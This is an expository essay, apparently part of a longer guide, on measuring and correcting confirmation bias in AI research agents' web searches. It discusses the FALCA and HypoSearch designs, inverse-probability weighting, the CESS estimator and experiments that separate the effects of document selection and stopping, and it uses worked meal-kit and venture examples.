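An agent that has spent 50 steps building a case for an answer may be a poor critic of it. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo et al., 2026) divides the work between two kinds of agent. A Searcher gathers evidence and proposes candidate answers. At intervals, each candidate goes to a separate Falsifier, which receives a summary of the work so far and searches for evidence that the candidate fails one of the question's conditions. The Falsifier returns a verdict of reject, survive or uncertain, with its sources and suggestions for further searches. The Searcher adds this report to its notes and continues.

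The Falsifier's instructions sensibly let a candidate survive only if there is direct support for the main conditions. If the search merely finds no contradiction, the verdict must be uncertain.

In one logged run, the Searcher had settled on Alibaba as the answer to a question about a company. The Falsifier pointed out that Alibaba did not match the listing year or the finance chief's background or appointment date. The Searcher then switched to VNET, which was correct.

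Dou and colleagues first added the Falsifier to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, without training the model for the task. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of the total gain came from WideSearch, which tests whether an agent can collect many facts, not whether it can reject a wrong answer. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 2.0 points, and the score on GAIA fell from 65.0 to 62.1. The larger Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern, gaining an average of 1.7 points on those four.

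Training made a larger difference. Dou and colleagues trained the 4B model on successful examples of this process, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded useful intermediate steps as well as correct final answers. The average rose to 64.7. When they removed the Falsifier from the full system, the average fell to 52.8. This is the paper's best evidence that the Falsifier helps, although a Searcher that has learned to rely on its reports may do particularly badly without them.

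Dou and colleagues did not directly measure whether the system reduces confirmation bias. They support their claim that it does with individual cases like the Alibaba one, but they did not count how much counter-evidence the agents found with and without the Falsifier.

For many of the questions, wrong answers are also unusually easy to rule out. If the answer must be a company that listed on a stock exchange in a certain year, one page showing that Alibaba listed in a different year eliminates Alibaba. But one bankrupt meal-kit company does not refute the claim that most meal-kit companies survive. To test a claim like that, the second agent should look for the missing closures and count them.

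Zhou and colleagues' system, HypoSearch, divides the search by hypothesis instead of by role. It starts one search branch for each hypothesis and gives it a limited budget. Each branch gathers evidence for and against its hypothesis, may revise it, and returns a summary of the evidence and what remains uncertain. The branches don't have access to each other's work, so an early success story in one cannot shape the queries in another. The system compares the summaries at the end.

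For the investor's question, one branch could start from the idea that meal-kit businesses last and another from the idea that most close. This addresses the early narrowing that Zhou and colleagues found in failed runs. But giving each branch the same budget can create the false balance described in the previous section if the final step treats two equally long summaries as equally strong evidence.

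*Failing to Falsify* (2026) covers how to evaluate and reduce the same habit, confirmation bias, in language models without web search. Xiao and Yu cite it as an example of interactive hypothesis testing, in which a model receives automatic feedback on its hypotheses. A remedy that works there may not work on the web, where a model can search for failures and still find mostly success stories.

None of these experiments measures whether an agent finds more failure cases when told to look for them, but an evaluator can test this. Suppose an old directory and a company register together identify 40 meal-kit companies that closed and 40 that survived. The evaluator runs the agent several times with its usual instructions and several times with an instruction to search for closures, using the same search budget, and calculates the share of each group it finds. If the agent finds more closed companies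 but far fewer survivors, the instruction has mostly replaced one bias with another. The evaluator also needs these shares to correct the agent's counts.

### The objection that this creates the opposite bias

Searching deliberately for failures, such as bankruptcies, makes the raw counts too pessimistic. Counts from a general search are too optimistic, so bias alone isn't a reason to avoid searching for failures. The remedy is to keep the extra cases and correct for how the agent found them.

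Suppose 1,000 ventures started and 800 failed. A general search finds 100 of the 200 successes and 40 of the 800 failures. A targeted search finds the same 100 successes but 200 of the failures.

| Search | Successes found | Failures found | Failed, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 29% |
| Targeted | 100 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 67% |
| Every venture | 200 | 800 | 80% |

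In this example, the targeted search still understates the failure rate, because it finds half of the successes but only a quarter of the failures. It would overstate the rate only if it found a larger share of the failures than of the successes.

To correct the counts, the evaluator divides the number found in each group by the share of that group that the search finds:

estimated number in group = number found / share found

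This gives 100 / 0.5 = 200 successes and 200 / 0.25 = 800 failures, which restores the true failure rate of 80%. The general search gives the same answer, since 40 / 0.05 is also 800. But each failure it found then represents 20 ventures instead of 4, so a single unusual case has five times as much influence on the result. Once the evaluator can correct the counts, the targeted search helps mainly by providing more failures to learn from.

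Calculating the 0.25 by dividing 200 by 800 requires knowing how many ventures failed, so using it to correct the failure rate is circular. If a register supplies the totals, the failure rate needs no correction, but the weights are still useful for other questions. Suppose that every venture received the same investment, and that each success returned three times the money invested and each failure a fifth of it. The ventures from the general search returned 2.2 times the money on average, and those from the targeted search 1.13 times. After weighting, the average is (200 × 3 + 800 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.76, so investors as a whole lost about a quarter of their money.

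If the totals are unknown, the evaluator has to estimate the share found from separate information. For example, the evaluator might use an old directory and a register to identify 40 ventures known to have failed. If the targeted search finds ten of them, it finds an estimated 25% of failures. But with only 40 known failures, the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 40%. The 200 failures found would then imply a total of between about 500 and 1,400, and a failure rate of between 71% and 88%, even if the share of successes found is known exactly. The estimated share will also be too high if the directory lists mainly large ventures, which are easier to find.

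These weights apply to whole outcome groups. Weights for individual documents require the recorded chance that the agent would open each one.

A reviewer that can only criticise has a similar effect on scores. After DealsFlow first scores an application, a second call to the same model reviews the scores and may lower them, but never raise them. With this step, the rank correlation between scores and investment outcomes rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.44, though Tang and Carson can't tell whether the lower-only rule was responsible or whether any second review would have done as well. But the average score fell by 4.2 points for write-offs and by 1.2 for the best investments, so a fund using such a reviewer would have to reset its pass mark to avoid rejecting more companies of both kinds.

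### What makes successes different

Investors often want to know what successful companies have in common. Suppose that 60% of the successes in the example had raised venture capital before launch, but so had 50% of the failures. An agent that reads only about the successes could easily conclude that raising venture capital before launch makes a company succeed.

The usual way to compare the two groups is an odds ratio. Among successes, the odds of having raised venture capital are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Among failures they are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5.

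| Ventures | Successes with venture capital | Failures with venture capital | Success rate with venture capital | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search | 60 of 100 | 20 of 40 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Targeted search | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 38% | 1.5 |
| Every venture | 120 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 23% | 1.5 |

The odds ratio is the same in every row, even though the apparent success rate ranges from 23% to 75%. This is why epidemiologists can study a rare disease by recruiting patients and healthy people separately, without knowing how common the disease is. An evaluator can likewise look for failures deliberately and still learn what distinguishes them from successes.

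An odds ratio of 1.5 can sound more impressive than it is. Of all 1,000 ventures, 20% succeeded. The success rate was 23% (120 of 520) for ventures that had raised venture capital and 17% (80 of 480) for those that had not. Even if this difference is real, it may be a poor reason to invest, since 77% of the ventures with venture capital failed. It also doesn't show that the money caused the success, because investors may have picked better companies.

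The odds ratio is reliable only if having venture capital does not affect which failures, or which successes, the agent finds. This is doubtful on the web, where a funding round usually produces news articles that stay online after the company closes. Suppose the targeted search finds 40% of the failures that had raised venture capital and 10% of those that had not. It still finds 200 failures, but 160 had raised venture capital and 40 had not. The odds of venture capital among these failures are 4 instead of 1. The odds ratio therefore falls to 1.5 / 4, or about 0.38, which makes venture capital look associated with failure. Dividing by the overall share of 0.25 would not correct this, because the search still finds a quarter of all failures.

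To check for this problem, the evaluator can reuse the list of known failures and compare the share the agent finds among failures with the trait to the share it finds among those without it. If the shares differ clearly, each subgroup needs its own weight.

### When the shares are unknown

The share of failures that a search finds is often unknown, so the estimated failure rate depends on an assumption about it. The evaluator should show how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. In the venture example, suppose the search finds half of the successes. If it also finds half of the failures, the 200 found imply a failure rate of 67%. If it finds a quarter of the failures, the rate is 80%, and if it finds a tenth, 91%. The rate depends only on the ratio between the two shares, so the raw figure of 67% is right only if failures and successes are equally easy to find. The evaluator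 therefore needs to judge how much harder failures are to find than successes, not the exact share of each.

A complete list of eligible companies removes most of this uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 meal-kit companies at random from an old industry directory and looks up each one. If 70 had closed within five years, 15 were still selling meal kits and the other 15 can't be traced, then between 70% and 85% of the sample failed. The figure is probably nearer 85%, because companies that closed leave fewer traces. The investor would learn more about the failure rate from these 100 careful lookups than from a thousand pages found through general searches.

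Without a list or a believable range for the shares, the report should not give a failure rate. It can state how many successes and failures the agent found, which searches found them, and which found nothing. It can also describe how the failures happened, and compare them with similar successes if it warns that some kinds of failure may be easier to find than others. "The search found 200 failed ventures and 100 successful ones" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that two thirds of ventures fail, so the report should state alongside it that the agent was looking for failures.

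## Correct the average with recorded selection probabilities

If the log records each document's selection probability, the chance that the agent would open it at a given step, every opened document can have its own weight instead of sharing one with its group. Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A person interviewers had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching counts as 100 people. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) applies the same rule to documents, so people can judge a sample of a collection and still get unbiased scores for the search engines under test.

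### One document from a pool of four

Suppose a pool holds two supporting documents (+1 each) and two opposing ones (−1 each), so the pool average is 0. The agent opens one document, with a 0.4 chance of choosing each supporting document and a 0.1 chance of choosing each opposing one. The opened average is therefore +1 in 80% of runs and −1 in 20%, and its expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

The correction divides the opened document's score by the number of documents in the pool times the probability of selecting that document. A supporting document gives 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625, and an opposing one gives −1 / (4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The opposing document counts four times as much because the agent was a quarter as likely to open it. Over many runs, the mean approaches 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is the pool average.

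The correction does not help much with a single run. Neither result is close to 0, and −2.5 is outside the scale. The average distance from the right answer is still 1, and the results are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 0.8. The correction helps when many runs are averaged. The mean of 100 corrected results would usually fall within 0.25 of 0, while the mean of 100 uncorrected results would be near +0.6.

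### Predict first, then correct the prediction

Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, reduces this spread by applying the weights to prediction errors instead of to the scores themselves. Before the search starts, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool from information that is already available, such as a title or a publisher. The mean of those predictions is a first estimate of the pool average. Each document the agent opens then reveals how wrong its prediction was, and the weighted errors correct the first estimate:

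raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × [(Y₁ − m₁) / (N p₁ s₁) + … + (Y_T − m_T) / (N p_T s_T)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of documents in the pool |
| m̄ | Mean predicted score over the whole pool |
| Y₁, Y₂, … | Actual score of the document opened in each round |
| m₁, m₂, … | Predicted score of that same document |
| p₁, p₂, … | Chance of selecting that document in that round, given the search so far |
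| s₁, s₂, … | Chance of reaching that round without stopping earlier |
| K | Maximum number of rounds |
| T | Number of rounds the agent actually completed |

In the four-document case there is one round, which the agent always reaches, so K, T and s₁ are all 1. If every prediction is 0, the formula gives the same 0.625 and −2.5 as before. If the model instead predicts +0.8 for the supporting documents and −0.8 for the opposing ones, each prediction is off by 0.2, and the estimate is +0.125 after a supporting document and −0.5 after an opposing one. Its mean is still 0, and its standard deviation falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

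Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't change its mean. If the model predicts +0.5 for all four documents, the two possible results are +0.81 and −3.25, which also average 0 over many runs.

### Why the raw estimate is right on average

In one round, the agent opens a given document with probability p, and the formula divides that document's error by N × p. The p cancels in the document's expected contribution, which is therefore its error divided by N. Summing these contributions over all the documents gives the pool's mean prediction error, and adding that to the mean prediction gives the pool average. The estimate is therefore correct on average whichever documents the agent prefers, as long as the log records their selection probabilities.

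The average also needs a correction for when the agent stops. Suppose an agent is equally likely to pick any of the four documents and may open up to two. It always continues after an opposing document, but only a quarter of the time after a supporting one. Its expected opened average is about +0.19 because it tends to stop after supporting documents. Dividing by s corrects this. Of every four runs that begin with a supporting document, one reaches the second round, and its second document counts four times to make up for the three runs that stopped. The formula also divides by K, the maximum number of rounds, rather than T, because dividing by T would give extra weight to the first document in a run that stopped early.

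Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is unbiased under conditions that a log can partly confirm:

- The model must make its predictions before the search and leave them unchanged.
- The recorded probabilities must be the ones that the search really used.
- At every step, every document in the pool must have some chance of selection, and every round must have some chance of happening.

The last condition applies even to documents the agent has already opened. In their experiments, a search could select the same document twice, and each selection counted. Most agents have no reason to reread a page. If an agent never does, the evaluator can treat the opened documents as known and use the weight only to estimate the rest. Suppose the agent in the four-document case has opened one supporting document and now picks from the other three, keeping its 4 to 1 preference. The estimate is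 (1 + 1/0.667) / 4 = 0.625 if the second document supports the claim, and (1 − 1/0.167) / 4 = −1.25 if the document opposes the claim. The agent picks a supporting document two thirds of the time, so the mean is again 0. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) starts with terms that are each unbiased in this way, then reweights them to reduce the variance.

In simulations where the conditions hold, the raw estimate does what the proof promises. Reversing a ranking of 30 documents moved the opened average by 0.75 and the raw estimate by 0.001. (A correction that gives the same answer under every search policy can't measure what a change of policy does to the evidence, so that needs separate experiments.)

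### Shrink the correction and clip the result

An estimate of −2.5 on a scale that ends at −1 is of little use to anyone, so CESS adds two steps. It keeps only a fraction λ of the correction, and then moves anything outside the scale to the nearest end:

CESS estimate = clip[m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)]

The result is the mean prediction when λ is 0 and the clipped raw estimate when λ is 1. In the main experiment, λ was about 0.55. Some of the other experiments clipped before shrinking, which gives different numbers. The table shows the results of both orders for the four-document case, with all predictions at 0 and λ at 0.5.

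| Estimate | After a supporting document | After an opposing document | Mean over many runs | Average distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened average | +1 | −1 | +0.60 | 1.00 |
| Raw estimate | +0.63 | −2.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shrink, then clip | +0.31 | −1.00 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| Clip, then shrink | +0.31 | −0.50 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

Both versions are closer to the truth in a typical run, but they are biased, and the proof covers only the raw estimate. The example also overstates the benefit of shrinkage, because the mean prediction happens to equal the pool average. An evaluator who ignored the agent and reported the mean prediction would have made no error. If the predictions had averaged +0.5, shrinkage would have pulled every estimate towards that wrong value.

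So λ has to be chosen without using the question under test. Xiao and colleagues chose it on separate questions and then kept it fixed. An evaluator who tried several values on the meal-kit question and kept the most plausible result would be setting the answer by their own expectations.

### Give a range when the agent cannot reach some documents

No weight can correct for a document whose chance of selection is zero. If an agent can never open insolvency records, because its search engine doesn't index them, the log contains nothing that could stand for them. CESS then reports an interval. The evaluator estimates the average of the reachable documents and supposes that the unreachable ones are first all against the claim and then all for it:

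lowest value = (1 − ρ) × reachable average − ρ

highest value = (1 − ρ) × reachable average + ρ

Here ρ is the unreachable share of the pool. If a quarter of the documents are unreachable and the rest average +0.4, the pool's average lies between 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The pool leans towards the claim even in the worst case, and at that reachable average it does so until ρ passes about 29%.

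The range doesn't account for chance error. It is calculated as if the reachable average were known, but in practice that average is estimated from a handful of opened documents, so a range that included chance error would be wider.

The interval also widens quickly as more of the pool becomes unreachable. In one simulation, Xiao and colleagues had the search always pick the same documents, which left 3.6% of the pool reachable on average. The interval then covered 1.93 of the 2 points on the scale. It contained the right answer in all 16,000 cases, but an interval that wide would be unlikely to miss it.

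An evaluator can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing documents. If the evaluator can safely assume that the unreachable quarter averages between −0.5 and +0.5, the range in the example becomes 0.175 to 0.425. That assumption would be unreasonable for insolvency records, since nearly all of them concern companies that failed. If the unreachable share is unknown, the evaluator can calculate the range for several values of ρ and report where the sign changes.

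### How much CESS improved the estimates

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical reviews and the studies they cover, with about 16 studies in each question's pool. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, wrote the queries, and each run selected four studies. The test ran each question with both models and with the studies in three orders (original, supporting first, and opposing first), for 1,200 runs in all.

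The second test put CESS into the public agent from the paired experiment described earlier and ran it on 36 debatable claims, for 216 runs in total. Its main analysis used only the first two documents of each run. A third test used the same claims and allowed up to ten rounds.

In the table, "error" is the mean distance from the pool average and "sensitivity" is ranking sensitivity. The ten-round test averages repeated runs before comparing the two orders, so its sensitivities can't be compared with the others.

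| Estimate | MS2: error | MS2: sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity | Ten rounds: error | Ten rounds: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened average | 0.1743 | 0.2445 | 0.5727 | 0.5849 | 0.4108 | 0.9574 |
| Mean prediction only | 0.2571 | 0 | 0.2404 | 0 | 0.4200 | 0 |
| Clipped correction, no shrinkage | 0.1893 | 0.2626 | 0.3053 | 0.1492 | – | – |
| Mean from other questions | 0.2733 | 0 | – | – | 0.2787 | 0 |
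| Opened average shrunk towards that mean | – | – | – | – | 0.2427 | 0.2393 |
| CESS | 0.1583 | 0.1481 | 0.2287 | 0.0746 | 0.3103 | 0.1608 |

CESS beat the opened average in every comparison. It cut the error by 9% and the ranking sensitivity by 39% on MS2, and cut them by 60% and 87% on the public agent. But the opened average is a weak baseline, and the weights look much less important in light of the other rows.

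On MS2, the correction without shrinkage did worse than no correction. With only four documents, weights this uneven add more error through variance than they remove by reducing bias. This shows in the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would carry as much information. For the public agent, the median was 1.7 after two selections and 2.8 after four, and in the ten-round test it was 4.35.

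On the public agent, predictions alone reduced the error to 0.2404 without using anything the agent had read. This was about 97% of the improvement that CESS achieved. CESS was exactly half as sensitive to ranking as the unshrunk version because it set λ to 0.5 and shrank towards a number that doesn't depend on the ranking. The evidence for the weights is stronger after four documents, where CESS had an error 0.046 lower than a version with equal ranking sensitivity that shrank the opened average towards the prediction without weights.

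Predictions will not always be this good. On MS2 they did much worse than the opened average. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), on estimating a model's error from a few labelled test items, warns that replacing true labels with predictions generally gives a biased estimate, and that the bias matters more as the labelling budget grows. Reading more documents reduces chance error but does not correct wrong predictions. That paper also settles on combining predictions with weights.

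The ten-round test gave the least favourable result for CESS. A simple rule had an error of 0.2427, compared with 0.3103 for CESS. The rule moved the opened average three quarters of the way towards the mean of 267 other questions, and it needed no probabilities or log. Even that mean alone did better than CESS. CESS was less sensitive to ranking than the simple rule (0.16 against 0.24), but it put the conclusion in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the plain opened average.

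I don't take this result as a recommendation for the simple rule. The rule works when the questions in a collection have similar pool averages, and an investor asking about meal kits has no reason to want an answer pulled towards the average for debatable claims. CESS also started from a poor prediction in this test, which gave every document in a pool the same value and had an error of 0.42. A better predictor might have changed the ranking. Still, an evaluator should try the simple rule before building anything more complicated.

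Xiao and colleagues also recalculated the ten-round results without the selection weights, changing nothing else. Ranking sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.43, while the error changed little, from 0.3103 to 0.3071. In this test, the weights made the estimate more stable but not more accurate. The correction for early stopping had no detectable effect on the error.

Shrinkage alone makes any estimate more stable, so the fairest way to compare two methods is to adjust the amount of shrinkage until they match on one measure, then compare them on the other. Across 28 settings, at equal error, CESS was detectably less sensitive to ranking than simple shrinkage in 10 and more sensitive in none. At equal sensitivity, CESS had detectably lower error in 3 settings and higher error in 10. The first comparison appears in the paper's conclusion, but the second appears only in an appendix. The comparisons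 suggest that the weights are worth using if the concern is that the order of results decides the answer, but may not be if the aim is to minimize error.

### What the evaluator needs the correction for

In all these experiments, Xiao and colleagues had a score for every document in the pool, so they could measure the error. An evaluator who has every score can average them and doesn't need CESS. CESS is for an evaluator who has a list of the documents but lacks the resources to read and score them all, and who wants to reuse what the agent has already read.

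Even then, a simpler alternative is to draw a few documents from the pool at random and score those. *Active Testing* (2021), which addresses the same problem for test items that are expensive to label, notes that random sampling is unbiased but can have a high variance, and that well-chosen unequal probabilities can reduce it. In that method, the evaluator chooses the probabilities to make the estimate precise. A search agent instead chooses documents because they look relevant, so its probabilities may well give a less precise estimate than random sampling.

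The average of five documents drawn at random from the 20-document meal-kit pool would be unbiased, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the corrected average from the agent's log is no more accurate than that, the evaluator would do better to read five random documents.

### Why commercial web search rarely supplies the probabilities

The public agent had known selection probabilities only because its substitute search tool drew documents at random and recorded each document's probability of being drawn. The smallest probability was about 1%, so no weight could become very large. The stopping decision in the ten-round test was also partly artificial, because the software made it at random, with a 75% or 10% chance of stopping depending on the model's recommendation.

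A commercial search engine returns only its top few results. Every other page has a selection probability of zero at that step, and the company doesn't reveal how close any of them came to being returned. The agent's next query might surface them, but the probability depends on every query the model could have written, and no product logs those queries. The model's choice among the returned results may involve some randomness, but the log usually contains only the choice.

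The engine's results also vary. *DR Tulu* (2025) sent 100 queries to Google twice. On average, 7.7 of the top ten results were the same when the two searches came close together, and 6.0 when they were a week apart. A page's real chance of selection therefore depends partly on variation unrelated to the agent.

The recorded probabilities must be the ones the search used. Asking the model how likely it was to open a page would not help, because its answer is only a prediction.

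In a test environment, the evaluator can add the randomness. For example, the search tool could follow the agent's choice 80% of the time and otherwise open a random document from the pool of 20. The agent's choice then has a probability of 0.81 and every other document 0.01, so the log is complete and every document can be opened. But the weights are very uneven. With all predictions at 0, the agent's own choice counts for ±0.06 and a random document for ±5, so nearly all the information comes from the random fifth of the openings. In effect, the evaluator has indirectly drawn a small random sample and disturbed the agent's search. Milder preferences, like those of the public agent's search tool, give more useful weights.

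### What repeated runs can offer

If selection probabilities weren't recorded, evaluators can estimate them by running the agent many times and counting how often it opens each page. This works for a small fixed pool of pages, but on the open web the counts per page are too small to give reliable estimates.

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. A typical report cited 79 different web addresses, and the median Jaccard overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or about two shared addresses. With these figures, the simple capture-recapture formula gives a very rough estimate of 79 × 79 / 2, or about 3,100, for the number of pages that such an agent might cite.

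With so many possible pages, ten runs are too few to measure the chance that the agent opens any particular one. If the agent opens a page in one run out of ten, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. A page with a 26% chance per run would still go unopened in all ten runs about 5% of the time, so the absence of a page from all ten runs doesn't show that the agent can't open it.

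Using the counts as weights achieves no more than pooling the runs, removing duplicates and treating the unseen pages as zeros. Suppose the evaluator estimates a page's chance of selection as the share of runs that opened it, weights the page by the inverse, and averages over the same runs. With ten runs, a page opened in five of them appears five times with a weight of 2, and a page opened in one appears once with a weight of 10, so both count ten times.

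Pooling the runs is still worth doing. In the meal-kit pool, an agent that averages +0.6 in each run might open all ten supporting documents and six of the ten opposing ones over its ten runs. The distinct documents then average (10 − 6) / 16 = +0.25, which is much closer to zero. The average stays above zero because no run opened the other four opposing documents.

The counts can also suggest how much is still missing. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen items from those that turned up once and those that turned up twice:

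unseen ≈ (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)

If ten runs open 40 pages exactly once and 10 exactly twice, about 40² / (2 × 10) = 80 pages remain unseen. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this formula to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find. The formula does not apply directly to the usual kind of screening software, so the paper introduces a new way of sampling the documents.

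Developers have good reasons to remove the variation that these methods rely on. A user who asks about the safety of a medicine should not get a different answer each time. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) treat differences between identical runs as a reliability problem. They reduced these differences by 22% on average while keeping research quality high, partly by combining several versions of the early search queries. But if an agent always opens the same five pages, every selection probability is 0 or 1, and repeating the run gives no information about the other pages in the pool.

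### When estimated probabilities help

Estimating probabilities for kinds of documents is more realistic than estimating them for single pages. Suppose the meal-kit pool has 8 company pages, all supporting the claim, and 12 other documents, of which 2 support it and 10 oppose it. Over 20 runs, the agent opens 100 documents, 70 of them company pages. Of the other 30, 5 support the claim and 25 oppose it, the same ratio as in the pool. The average of the opened documents is (75 − 25) / 100 = +0.5. Weighting each kind by its share of the pool gives the pool's correct average, 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−20/30) = 0.

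Now suppose the agent also prefers good news within the second group, and opens 12 supporting and 18 opposing documents there. The weighted average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−6/30) = +0.28. The weights remove the effect of the agent's preference for company pages but not its preference for good news, because they contain no information about the second preference.

How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator has recorded what drives the choice. In a simulation by Xiao and colleagues, probabilities estimated from visible features of the ranking did as well as exact ones, with errors of 0.0570 and 0.0576. But the simulation applied only a small share of the correction (λ = 0.05), so mistakes in the weights could not have much effect.

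Outside web retrieval, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured what happens when an evaluator tests a model's reasoning only on the questions it answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, this raised one model's score by 7.4 percentage points. The number of operations in a task, a reasonable measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of that gap, so weights built from that number alone would probably have left more than half of the bias in place.

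Inaccurate weights can increase bias. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018), on a method that uses genetic variants to study the causes of disease, simulated a selection process and then corrected for it with a model that omitted one of the causes of selection. The correction introduced more bias than it removed when the risk factor under study had only a weak effect on who entered the sample, but it still reduced bias when the effect was strong. For search agents, this suggests using estimated weights when the earlier tests have found a large skew and leaving a small skew uncorrected.

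Experiments give better estimates of how rank affects selection than guesswork does. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) describes how to measure the effect of rank on people's clicks by swapping the results at two fixed ranks and comparing how often people click. An evaluator can do this with an agent and saved result lists. If the agent opens the same pages 60% of the time in first place and 15% of the time in fifth, it is four times as likely to open a page in first place as in fifth. The method gives only relative chances, and only for pages that the engine displayed.

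The evaluator can estimate how easily a page surfaces by counting the queries that return it. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich (2008), in *Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index*, wanted to sample a search engine's pages at random using only its public search box. Sending random queries and picking random results favours long pages, because they match more queries. To correct for this, the researchers gave each page a lower weight the more queries it matched in a large fixed set.

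Bar-Yossef and Gurevich's first method used a page's text to estimate how many queries would return it, and the estimate was often wrong. A page can contain the right words and still be missing from the results, perhaps because it ranks below the cut-off. In *Efficient Search Engine Measurements*, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich (2010) tested methods on a search engine they had built, with 2.4 million pages. An earlier method that relied on page text misjudged the total number of pages by 60%. Their new method sent a few extra queries for each sampled page to check which ones returned it, and its bias was 0.01%. An evaluator could likewise check how many of the queries from an agent's repeated runs return each page in the pool. That measures the chance that a page appears in the results, and the swap test adds the chance that the agent opens it.

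The evaluator can check the probabilities, however they were obtained, without reading the documents. Over many openings, the average of 1 / (N × p) should be close to the share of the pool that the agent can reach. In the four-document case, where every document is reachable, the average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. If the average comes out at 0.75, either a quarter of the pool is unreachable or the probabilities are wrong, and the evaluator should find out which before correcting anything.

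## Find which search decision caused the skew

A corrected average estimates what the pool supports, but it doesn't explain why the agent's average was different. To find the cause, the evaluator can change one search decision at a time and compare the evidence the agent opens. If that isn't possible, they can trace individual documents through the log to see where each one dropped out.

### Why a corrected estimate cannot show the cause

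In the earlier pool of four documents, the agent's preference for supporting documents gave an expected average of +0.6 across the documents it opened. An equally strong preference for opposing documents would give −0.6, so changing the search policy changes the expected average by 1.2. After correction, both policies average 0, but this doesn't mean they had similar effects on the evidence the agent opened.

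Xiao and colleagues prove that this always happens. Let O(g) be the expected opened average under a search policy g. The effect of replacing policy g′ with g is:

τ = O(g) − O(g′)

Now take any estimate C that equals the pool average θ* on average, under every policy that gives each document and each round some chance. Then:

E[C(g) − C(g′)] = θ* − θ* = 0

The difference between two corrected estimates therefore equals τ only when τ is zero. This follows by subtraction for any such correction, not only CESS. In practice, CESS also shrinks and clips its estimates, so some difference between policies can remain. But the size of that difference depends on the amount of shrinkage as well as on the search, so it doesn't measure the effect either.

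### Four versions of one search

Measuring the effect of each search decision requires an experiment. Xiao and colleagues ran each search in four versions, combining two ways of choosing documents (at random or by the agent) with two ways of stopping (after ten rounds or when the agent decided). They tested two models on 200 questions from the MS2 medical reviews and repeated each version three times, for a total of 4,800 runs. The agent averaged about five rounds when it could decide when to stop.

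Write θ for the expected opened average in each version. The first subscript is 1 if the agent chooses the documents, and the second is 1 if it decides when to stop. The effects are:

selection effect = θ₁₀ − θ₀₀

stopping effect = θ₀₁ − θ₀₀

interaction = θ₁₁ − θ₁₀ − θ₀₁ + θ₀₀

For the meal-kit question, an evaluator might get these invented averages:

| Document choice | Always ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
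|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Agent | +0.40 | +0.60 |

The selection effect is +0.40, the stopping effect is +0.05 and the interaction is 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.05 + 0 = +0.15. They add up to the full skew of +0.60. An interaction like this could arise if the agent opens its favourite pages first, because stopping early then cuts off mainly opposing pages, whereas with random choice it cuts off both sides more evenly.

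These definitions start from a random search, which nobody would use in practice. An evaluator who wants to know what a repair would achieve should start from the real agent. Making that agent always run ten rounds would lower the average from +0.60 to +0.40. The improvement of 0.20 is four times the stopping effect of 0.05 because this change also removes the interaction.

The selection effect can also include changes in later searches, because the models wrote new queries in response to the documents they had read. The experiment didn't vary the rules for writing queries, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. An evaluator could test this by running each of the four versions twice, once with the agent's own queries and once with a fixed list of neutral ones.

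### What this allows for a single question

Xiao and colleagues used an intraclass correlation to measure how repeatable the effects were. The correlation is close to 1 when the differences between questions persist across repeated runs, and close to 0 when they are mostly chance. Over three runs, it was about 0.68 for the selection effect and 0.10 for the stopping effect, with almost the same values for both models.

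With repeatabilities of 0.68 for selection and 0.10 for stopping, three runs of one question give moderate evidence about the selection effect and almost none about the stopping effect. Suppose both effects average zero across many questions, and three runs of the meal-kit question give +0.30 for each. A standard estimate of the true effect multiplies the measured effect by its repeatability, which gives 0.68 × 0.30 = +0.20 for selection and 0.10 × 0.30 = +0.03 for stopping. The stopping effect would need about 57 runs of each version to become as repeatable as the selection effect is with three, by the usual formula for averaging more runs.

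Early stopping can still do harm even if its effect has low repeatability. If it moved every question by the same +0.1, the effect would not vary between questions and the correlation would be near zero. Xiao and colleagues don't report the average size of either effect, so we can't tell from their figures which one matters more overall. They sensibly keep the measured effects with their uncertainty instead of assigning each question a single cause.

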